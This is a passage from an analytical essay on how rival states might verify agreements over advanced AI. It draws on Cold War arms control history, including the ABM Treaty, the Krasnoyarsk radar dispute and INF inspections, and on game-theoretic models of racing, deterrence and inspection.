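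Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a single condition covers both cases. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left to divide after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. A first-strike advantage counts as such a shift, because a side that decides not to attack gives the advantage to its rival. Between very patient states, peace fails when one side's chance of victory is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of what they are fighting over that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of it, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

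A race for advanced AI could produce a shift of this size. The leader might offer its rival a share of the future benefits in return for being left alone to build the system, but afterward it would have little reason to keep the deal. Fearon mentions one remedy from the classical balance of power, in which states that gained territory were expected to allow others compensating gains. The AI equivalent would be for the leader to hand over chips or models before its lead became decisive, but a leader hoping to win has little reason to do that.

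### Whether advanced AI offers such a prize

The argument that a lead could last depends on AI that improves AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that a state whose AI systems do all of its AI research could leap ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might then develop weapons no rival could match. They point out that the leading companies are planning for such research, and quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

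Suppose the leader is six months ahead when AI takes over its research and makes it ten times faster. Six months later, when the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. But if the follower then speeds up by the same factor, it is still only six months behind. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader can use those six months to do something the follower can't undo, such as disabling the follower's research, or if research keeps accelerating in a way the follower can't copy.

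There are several reasons to expect the follower to catch up. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that small gaps before AI automates research are weak evidence of small gaps afterwards. But they also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and a follower that can steal the leader's best model does not have to repeat the leader's research.

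A lead in AI may also be slow to turn into power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations take a long time to adopt even very capable AI. Even a brilliant missile defence design protects nobody until factories have built the interceptors and an army has tested them. AI could speed up this work too, but probably not to the pace of research done entirely on computers.

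Neither case is conclusive, because nobody has yet seen AI do all the research. The deal depends more on what each government believes than on which case is right, because q and W in the calculation are the potential cheat's own estimates. A government that wrongly puts its chance of success at 40 percent will attempt the breakout. A rival that expects this may attempt one first.

### Racing and safety

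A race can also make winning more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if the other team wins safely, where e (enmity) measures how much a team minds losing.

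With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result takes a few steps.

1. Let the leader be ahead by Δ and choose safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).
3. The follower therefore holds back only if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader chooses the highest safety that keeps the follower back, which is Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

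With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If the teams minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), the risk would fall to 60 percent. The risk is highest in a close race between bitter rivals, and two dominant rivals may well be in such a race.

In this model, disaster is more likely when the teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and about 67 percent on average if both teams know both capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Evidence of how capable a rival is may therefore intensify a race, while evidence that the rival is keeping a deal should calm it. But the model doesn't include agreements, and each team chooses its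 level of safety only once.

The danger also makes a breakout less attractive to a government that takes the danger seriously. If winning brings a one in three chance of a disaster worth −9, the expected value of winning falls from 9 to 3. That is no more than the deal yields, so a very patient side would gain nothing from a breakout even if it were certain to win. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still value winning at 9.

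### Making the prize smaller

Nuclear rivals found a way to reduce W. Under mutual assured destruction, even a well-executed surprise attack would have left the attacker in ruins. Because both arsenals were large and roughly equal, a side that secretly built another hundred warheads would also have gained very little. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side agreed to remain vulnerable by limiting its missile defences, which protected this balance. In Fearon's model, too, an advantage for the side that strikes second widens the range of deals that both will keep.

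Daley doubts that AI offers a similar basis for restraint, because a race that may end in a lasting monopoly does not leave the two sides equally vulnerable. Existing nuclear arsenals may still limit the value of winning, because a state with far better AI cannot safely dominate a rival that can destroy its cities. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might remove this protection, for example through much better missile defences. If so, the value of winning depends on how soon the leader could find and stop almost all of its rival's missiles, including those on submarines.

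### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Another approach is to reduce q, the chance that a breakout succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power can sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025), Delaney describes the likely means as cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

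The proposal has three main premises. If only one state had superintelligence, it could dominate all the others. Its rivals could not trust a promise not to do so, for the reasons Fearon and Powell give. And they could stop it in time, because frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

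Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on sabotage that is supposed to prevent the breach, not avenge it. Hendrycks and Khoja infer that MAIM does not require the victim to know who carried out the attack. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison makes MAIM look somewhat better than it should, because Iran could not retaliate in kind, whereas the United States and China could each do the other enormous damage.

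**Whether sabotage deters.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may decide to risk continuing. This is close to Iklé's complaint about weak penalties. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state must spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and doing so reveals its intentions.

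The earlier calculation supports part of each view. Sabotage can sustain a deal without extra punishment if it pushes q below the limit. But a state can try again after a failure. If sabotage stops nine attempts out of ten, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 27 percent, which is above the 25 percent limit in the example. Sabotage therefore has to work almost every time, or a failed attempt has to bring a penalty beyond the loss of the project.

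Sabotage could escalate if a state acting on poor intelligence attacked a harmless project and the victim struck back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that MAIM would reduce it by having states agree in advance on what would provoke sabotage and start with milder forms. They add that the threshold for sabotage need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

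The reply is partly convincing. Clear warnings should prevent some mistakes, but the cyber example concerns an attack whose effects everyone would notice. A rival's AI research can become more automated gradually, with no comparably visible event, so two governments may sincerely disagree about whether it has crossed the line. A race is dangerous without MAIM, but that does not show that threats of sabotage make it safer.

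**Detecting a bid in time.** David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) identifies a key assumption behind such schemes, that there is a stage of AI progress when rivals can both notice a project and stop it. Abecassis argues that AI could go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could draw the line earlier if the transition were faster.

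Drawing it earlier gives more time but also forbids more ordinary research, which makes the deal worth less to both sides. Work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on preventive war suggests that much depends on visibility. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to arm, so rivals who can see the preparations can deter such shifts by threatening war. When rivals can't see them, the state may be tempted to present a finished weapon, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone.

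The decisive-prize calculation gives a rough idea of how good the monitoring would have to be. If an unnoticed breakout would succeed 60 percent of the time and one noticed in time never would, the rival would have to notice an attempt in time at least 58 percent of the time to keep its chance of success below the 25 percent limit. If W were 21 instead of 9, the required detection rate would rise to at least 83 percent.

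## Monitoring from a distance

During the Cold War, each superpower relied mainly on its own instruments to detect when the other broke an agreement. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, radar, seismometers and other equipment with which a state monitors another from outside. A state can use this equipment without its rival's permission or a neutral verifier. But the equipment detects only what is observable from outside, so negotiators who depend on it have to choose terms whose violation could be detected that way.

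### The agreements of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two such agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement (1972) froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited defences against such missiles and had no end date.

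Both agreements mostly limit large objects that a satellite can count. Silos are easier to count than missiles because they take a long time to dig and stay in place, while a missile can be kept in a warehouse. Under the Interim Agreement, neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launch tubes, and the Soviet Union 62 with 950. The ABM Treaty let each side defend its capital and one missile field, with at most 100 launchers at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per side. The drawback of counting launchers was that the Interim Agreement put no limit on warheads, and both sides went on to fit several to each missile.

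Mobile weapons are harder to count than fixed ones. The ABM Treaty bans mobile defences, which makes monitoring easier because a single sighting proves a breach. The American delegation wanted the same ban for mobile offensive missiles but dropped it to get the Interim Agreement signed. It then announced that the United States would consider deploying such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement also restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides failed to agree on a definition of the term, and better surveillance could not have resolved that disagreement.

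Both agreements include the same provisions on monitoring. Each side would use its national technical means to check compliance, and would not interfere with the other side's or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Under the ban on concealment, putting a roof over a shipyard may itself be a breach, in which case the other side would not have to prove what was underneath. The American delegation told the Soviets that it cared particularly about how the ban applied to places where submarines were fitted out or berthed. The ban exempts existing construction and overhaul practices, so a side could keep using the sheds it already had.

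The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet delegations raised and answered complaints. The commission could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. But because the meetings were private, the accuser did not have to show the world what its satellites could see, and the accused could stop doing something without admitting that it had been wrong.

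The early record was good. A historical note published with the treaty records that whenever the United States raised a question in the commission, the Soviets either stopped the activity or gave information that eased American concern. One case involved new Soviet silos, which would have broken the freeze if they had been built for missiles. The Soviets explained that they were underground launch control centres. Critics of SALT still listed the silos among the alleged violations, for example in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*.

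This record may be partly due to how little the ABM Treaty initially required of Moscow. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) cites the historian and general William Odom, who concluded that Soviet leaders welcomed the treaty because their defensive technology was not ready and they preferred to spend the money on offensive missiles. If so, the treaty was at first shallow in the sense of Downs and colleagues, and Moscow gave up little by complying.

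### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty restricted some radars as well as launchers. A state could stockpile interceptors and launchers in secret and deploy them quickly, but a nationwide defence would also need very large radars to track incoming warheads. The Soviet ones took roughly five to seven years to build, and nobody could hide them from a satellite. Watching for their construction could therefore give years of warning before a breakout.

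Each side still wanted radars to warn of an attack. The treaty allowed new ones only if they faced outward from the edge of a country's territory, where they are less useful for directing a defence of the interior. American negotiators also asked for the right to approve large radars built for other purposes, and then for advance notice of them. The Soviets refused both, and the treaty left radars for tracking satellites unrestricted.

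In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was designed to be about 80 metres tall. Analysts estimated that work had begun in 1981 or 1982, so American satellites had missed it for a year or more. Koch and colleagues suggest that nobody had a reason to search that region closely.

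The United States brought up the radar before the commission a few months later. The Soviet delegation replied that it was for tracking satellites, and that nobody could judge compliance until it was operating. The Americans pointed out that a radar for tracking satellites would be tilted upward, while this one faced the horizon. Even critics of President Reagan's policy found the Soviet explanation unconvincing.

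Americans disagreed more about why the Soviets had put the radar at Krasnoyarsk. Some Pentagon officials thought the Soviets chose the site so that the radar could direct interceptors. Supporters of this view noted that a radar on the northeastern border would have given six more minutes of warning, according to the 1985 press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded in 1986 that the radar's main purpose was to close the last gap in Soviet early warning. Former Soviet officials later gave a similar account. They had first considered a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, but building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. They knew that building at Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty but expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality.

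The location was illegal on either account. But a government saving money on construction is much less alarming than one preparing a breakout, and a photograph of the building could not show which the government was doing.

From October 1985 the Soviets offered to stop work if the United States stopped building radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. They called those radars illegal because neither was on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising older radars, as the treaty allowed. Because there was no judge to rule on either side's charge, Moscow could treat the two charges as equivalent and try to trade one for the other.

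Soviet officials were more candid among themselves. Vitaly Katayev (1986), who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that December that the radar did contradict the treaty. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) published this and other Soviet papers on the dispute. By the time Katayev wrote, at least some officials on both sides agreed on the facts, and the remaining question was what Moscow could get for giving up the radar.

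In September 1987 the Soviets let members of the US Congress visit the radar. They and those with them took more than 1,000 photographs, but the visit didn't settle the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported their view that the radar did not break the treaty "at this time" because it was unfinished. The Reagan administration held that the breach began with construction, which is the only reading that preserves the years of warning. Four months before the visit, the House of Representatives had voted 416 to 0 that the radar was a violation, and Reagan cited that vote in his December 1987 compliance report.

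The Soviet Union then made concessions slowly. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the radar had to be dismantled. A month later five senior Soviet officials signed a memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, which cited Thule and, as Hoffman reads it, advised seeking American concessions in exchange for action on the radar. In 1988 Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research. He agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions in September 1989, more than six years after its discovery.

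The following month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman calls this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum two years earlier.

### What the United States did meanwhile

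For most of those six years the United States complained. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (August 1983) accused the administration of being strangely silent, a drawback of raising complaints in private. From 1984 the government published its findings, and its language hardened. It described the radar as "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984, and by 1988 as a significant violation of a central element of the treaty.

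Penalties were harder to find. In 1985 Reagan asked the Pentagon for possible responses to Soviet violations. In May 1986 he chose mainly to continue the weapons programmes and missile defence research he already wanted. He also ended the policy of observing SALT II, a 1979 treaty on offensive weapons that the United States had never ratified. Koch and colleagues find no response aimed specifically at Krasnoyarsk. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential prerequisite for new ones, and nine months later he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

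The obvious penalty was to end the ABM Treaty. Declaring the radar a "material breach" would have given the United States legal grounds to do so, but Powell told Reagan in a July 1988 memorandum that his advisers were split. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed the declaration. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, they argued that the United States had no forbidden project it wanted to start, whereas the Soviets could build a nationwide defence fairly quickly if the treaty collapsed. Carrying out the threat meant to enforce the treaty would therefore have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

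The United States instead withheld new strategic arms agreements, which the Soviets wanted. In August 1988 it declared that the radar made such agreements impossible, and it signed the next one, START, in 1991, after Moscow had admitted the breach and begun dismantling the site. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, but they think Moscow might have resisted longer without Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. With only one case, it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

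The Krasnoyarsk radar is fairly good evidence that monitoring from a distance can detect violations, but poor evidence that detection deters them. Satellites found the radar years before it could have worked, and it never became operational. However, the Soviets had expected the Americans to find it and built it anyway. The six-year dispute was tolerable only because the radar was slow to build. If it had taken six months, the Soviets could have finished it before the Americans complained a second time.

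Instruments can also make a rival look stronger than it is, because from a distance it is hard to tell whether a rival is hiding a weapon or a weakness. In 1985 the Pentagon published a drawing of a domed building at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test site, firing a laser into the sky, and claimed that the Soviets had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to visit the site. Central Committee staff objected that visitors would notice how old the equipment was, and the committee refused. When American scientists did visit in 1989, they found lasers of a kind that Western factories could buy and a computer wired together from transistor boards.

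### Encrypted test flights

A missile on a test flight radios measurements, such as its acceleration, back to its engineers. The other side's ships and listening posts can record these signals, called telemetry. Analysts can then use them to estimate features that photographs don't show, such as how much weight the missile can carry.

SALT II made it important to estimate a missile's size and carrying capacity from a distance. The treaty allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A modified old missile counted as new if its size or carrying capacity changed by more than 5 percent, or if it changed in certain other ways. An understanding attached to the treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification.

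The Soviets encrypted much of their missile-test telemetry, and the Reagan administration accused them of breaking SALT II's limits on encryption. The 1987 *National Security Decision Directive 260* included SALT II in what it described as a pattern of Soviet violations. Soviet negotiators asked which measurements the Americans needed. The Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what their listening posts could pick up and what their analysts could infer from it.

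The rule against encryption that impeded verification was almost impossible to apply. Both sides would have had to know what the monitoring side could learn by other means, which it had good reason to keep secret. A flat ban would have avoided this problem, and START later came close to one by prohibiting most encryption and requiring the two sides to exchange recordings of their test flights.

### Three inspections or seven

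Some activities leave traces that instruments can detect but not identify. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

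Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, given that every visit would create opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never resolved these differences, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

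A year earlier, Melvin Dresher, the mathematician who co-invented the prisoner's dilemma, had analysed how to use such a quota. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors under a test ban. The violator knows the quota and can count the inspections.

The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. The violator can cheat at most once. It gets +1 if it cheats undetected, −1 if the inspector catches it and 0 if it complies throughout. The inspector loses whatever the violator gains. An inspection always detects cheating in the same period and never detects cheating from an earlier one.

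| Payoff to the violator | It cheats in period 1 | It waits for period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | +1 | 0 |

The bottom right entry is 0 because an inspector who still has the visit will certainly use it in period 2, so the violator complies. The inspector has to choose at random when to visit, because the violator can exploit any predictable plan. If the inspector always visits in period 1, the violator cheats in period 2, and if the inspector always waits, the violator cheats in period 1.

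Let p be the probability that the inspector visits in period 1. Cheating at once is worth −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p to the violator. Waiting is worth p, because it pays only if the inspector has already used the visit. The inspector does best by making these equal:

1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3.

The game is then worth 1/3 to the violator. The violator also cheats in period 1 with probability 1/3. Over the whole game, it cheats undetected with probability 4/9, gets caught with probability 1/9 and complies with probability 4/9.

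With three periods and still one inspection, waiting is worth more. If the inspector visits in period 1, the violator can cheat safely later. If not, they are in the two-period game, which is worth 1/3. The condition becomes

1 − 2p = p + (1 − p)/3, so p = 1/4,

and the game is worth 1/2 to the violator. In general, one inspection over n periods leaves the violator with (n − 1)/(n + 1), which approaches the full prize of 1 as n grows.

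Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved the game for any number of periods and inspections and any size of penalty. His formula gives a rough idea of what was at stake in 1963. Suppose that seismometers record 20 ambiguous tremors a year, that the violator can pass off one test as any of them, and that it loses as much if caught as it gains from a successful test. If a successful test is worth 1, the game is worth 0.72 to the violator with three inspections and 0.37 with seven. If the penalty is ten times as large, the value with three inspections falls to 0.16. A government that can make the penalty severe needs fewer inspections, so the two sides could in principle have traded inspections for penalties.

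If the annual quota of inspections is smaller than the number of tremors, a violator can still expect to gain, because the inspector may run out of visits. A fixed quota therefore creates a problem like the known last round of a repeated game. Von Stengel suggests studying an agreed overall frequency of inspections instead, with a public random device to set their timing.

He also proved that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it, the best inspection plan doesn't depend on how many violations the other side intends or has already got away with. The inspector only has to know how many periods and visits remain.

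The basic model leaves out inspections that miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The survey *Inspection games in arms control* describes how later research brought in the statistics of measurement error. A test ban would have involved both kinds of mistake.

### Announcing the odds

The analysis so far has assumed that the inspector gains whatever the violator loses. In 1966 Michael Maschler, one of the theorists who advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, dropped this assumption. A government that catches its rival cheating has avoided being fooled, but the agreement has still failed, so that government too would have preferred its rival to comply.

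Maschler considered an inspector that announces its odds in advance and commits to them, for instance by letting a roulette wheel decide each period whether to inspect. Both sides know the odds, but the wheel's result stays secret until the violator has acted. In the two-period game the announced probability is still 1/3, which leaves the violator indifferent between cheating at once and waiting. A tiny increase makes waiting better, so the violator complies for as long as the inspector has a visit left.

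Suppose that the inspector loses 0.5 if it catches a violation and 1 if it misses one. Without an announcement, the violator cheats in period 1 with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is also 2/3. With an announcement, the violator never cheats in period 1 and cheats in period 2 only if the wheel has assigned the visit to period 1, so the inspector's expected loss falls to 1/3. The violator's expected gain is 1/3 either way, but the inspector does better with an announcement because the violator is no longer caught.

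This depends on the inspector carrying out the inspections it promised. Once it expects compliance, it would rather skip the visit, and a violator that foresees this will start cheating again. Two rivals would need a wheel that both trust to decide when inspections happen, and a rule that the inspector must follow the result, even in a year when its diplomats would prefer not to cause trouble.

### How much certainty is enough

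An analyst can use the inspection game to estimate how much a violator expects to gain under a given quota, but not to determine how much gain the other side should tolerate. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of nuclear verification that the ability to monitor does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Politicians decide how much risk to accept, within constraints set by evidence about the limits of instruments and the resources that evasion requires.

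A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called cavity decoupling. The effect is real, but using it means finding suitable rock, digging the cavity unnoticed and containing the explosion. Opponents of a complete test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised the practical difficulties and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides used genuine science, but their standards for how much risk of evasion to accept did not follow from it.

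The argument continued into the 1980s. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, Reagan declined to follow, citing doubts about verification. In July 1986 Velikhov and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, began installing seismic monitors near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk to show that monitoring was feasible. To satisfy the Soviet military, they agreed to switch the monitors off if testing resumed. The episode probably did more to show that access was possible than that the monitors would detect cheating.

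Sceptics of arms control reply that a tolerant standard invites cheating. *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (Trachtenberg 2026) collects remarks by several former American officials who hold versions of this view. One of them, Christopher Ford, argues that leaders who value a treaty hesitate to find a breach because the finding would oblige them to act. Russia began testing a cruise missile banned by treaty in 2008, but the United States did not publicly accuse it until 2014 or announce its withdrawal from the treaty until 2019. The Reagan administration had made the related argument that small violations left unanswered become precedents for larger ones.

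Most of this evidence concerns slow responses rather than poor detection. Stricter monitoring would not have stopped the Krasnoyarsk radar, whose builders expected satellites to see it. Koch and colleagues studied four cases and found that the fear of detection and punishment did not prevent violations in any of them. They chose only cases in which somebody had cheated, which could make deterrence look weaker than it is. They reply that arms control agreements without violations are rare. Either way, their advice to decide on likely responses before signing a treaty seems sound, because a government that has already chosen its response has less reason to pretend that the evidence is unclear.

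The certainty of detection a treaty needs also depends on how much one successful breach would gain. One secret nuclear test would have added little to either superpower's arsenal in 1963, so even a modest chance of detection might have been adequate. In the earlier example of a breakout that wins outright, the required detection rate rose from 58 to 83 percent as the prize grew. Two governments with identical instruments can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to sign if they disagree about how large the prize is.

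A stricter standard usually means more access, which Daley expects to start a cycle. A state that fears spying restricts what its rival may see, the restriction leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. In 1963, each additional inspection Washington requested meant another visit by people Moscow had reason to suspect of spying.

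## Mutual inspection and the secrets it reveals

Verifying limits on mobile missiles or laboratory work requires inspectors on site, and two rivals with no neutral verifier can only send their own. The superpowers still feared spying, which had divided them in 1963, but by the late 1980s they were admitting each other's inspectors under rules meant to show whether each side was complying while revealing little else.

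### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that launchers for these missiles could avoid detection by satellites by moving at night. The two sides therefore checked each other in five ways.

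1. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and missile sites, with numbers, dimensions and photographs, and updated it every six months.
2. In July and August 1988, inspectors visited the listed sites and counted what was there.
3. Inspectors watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692.
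4. Each side could make short-notice visits to listed sites, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. A team announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after landing, and its hosts then had nine hours to get it there.
5. Each side could station inspectors permanently at the gate of one factory on the other's territory.

Inspectors watched factory gates because a state that destroys its missiles can build new ones. The Soviet factory was at Votkinsk, roughly 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Up to 30 American inspectors lived nearby and checked every departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. They could look inside eight missile canisters a year, and they later installed an X-ray scanner. According to Coe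 and Vaynman, the Americans wanted a sensor that would show whether a missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. In March 1990, while the two sides were still arguing about how to operate the scanner, the Soviets sent several missiles through the gate without letting the Americans scan them. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II.

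Because every inspection right was mutual, each side had to consider how the inspections it requested would affect itself. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

The same consideration restrained the inspectors themselves. The American agency that sent teams to Soviet sites also escorted Soviet teams around American ones, so its staff knew that if Americans overstepped at Votkinsk, the Soviets could do the same at Magna. Such small-scale retaliation is quick and proportionate, and neither side has to end the treaty to carry it out. But the threat of it restrains a side only to the extent that the side has secrets of its own to protect.

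Inspectors were most likely to miss anything left off the lists. In 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s, a banned type of missile, which the Soviet Union had supplied and never declared. The right to inspect also expired after 13 years, in 2001. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the time limit as a way to reduce the long-term risk of spying. Russia began testing its banned cruise missile seven years after inspections ended, but continued visits might not have caught it because inspectors could not go wherever they liked.

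### Measuring each other's explosions

The superpowers also used reciprocal visits to address a long dispute about underground nuclear tests. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they had agreed to keep such tests below 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration, relying on data from distant seismometers, charged that the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit.

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude, but explosions of the same yield produce higher magnitudes at some test sites than at others. By commonly used formulas, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and about 6.1 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, because the rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the energy. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of that size would estimate its yield at more than 450 kilotons. American analysts corrected for this difference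 but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The Soviets preferred seismometers. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

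The experiment gave American seismologists a Soviet explosion whose yield their own side had measured directly. It supported the view that the Soviets had been keeping to the limit, which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had also concluded that year. The accusation of cheating became much harder to sustain, though one explosion could not prove that every earlier test had been legal. The experiment did not settle which method was better, and a 1990 protocol to the treaty allowed both. The protocol also let the host fit devices that stopped the cable from picking up signals that might reveal the bomb's design.

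### When no level of access will do

Inspectors at Votkinsk and Semipalatinsk could learn what they needed without learning much else. Coe and Vaynman modeled when this is possible. In their model, two states, A and B, are bargaining over a dispute. B could arm in secret, and A could respond with war or an arms race.

1. Without a deal B arms, because a stronger B can demand better terms. A may then respond, at a cost to both.
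2. In a deal, A offers B better terms as long as B does not arm. The most that A can offer is the surplus, S, which is what the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict.
3. Suppose that each secret attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ, and that A detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. B complies if

   δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

   where G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. The left side is what B expects to lose when A finds out, and the right side is what B expects to gain by trying.
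4. This sets a minimum for τ. If A's satellites and spies already reach it, the deal needs no inspections. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in.
5. Inspectors also learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, A would do better by using this knowledge against B than by keeping the deal. That level is the most that B can safely allow.
6. If A needs more access than B can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both would prefer one.

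The earlier example of a decisive breakout, in which a rival had to notice at least 58 percent of attempts in time, gives a rough illustration. Suppose that satellites alone notice 20 percent of attempts, that full access would raise this to 100 percent, and that partial access helps in proportion. The rival then needs 48 percent of full access. Suppose also that full access would raise the rival's payoff from an unrestrained race from 1 per period to 6, again in proportion. But with more than 40 percent of full access, a very patient rival prefers the race to the 3 per period it gets from the deal.

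| | Access needed to deter cheating | Most access that is safe | Possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 48% | 40% | None |
| Better satellites notice 60% of attempts | 0% | 40% | Without inspections |
| A new sensor halves what inspectors give away | 48% | 80% | With inspections |

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however quickly B could arm and however decisive its new weapons would be. With perfect monitoring, A could respond to cheating just as well as it would have responded to B's arming without a deal, so signing leaves it no worse off. The earlier calculation for a decisive breakout was less optimistic mainly because its payoffs were fixed, whereas this model lets A offer B concessions on other matters in exchange for restraint. But a state that expects to win a race outright might demand concessions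 so large that its rival's government could not survive making them.

### The historical evidence

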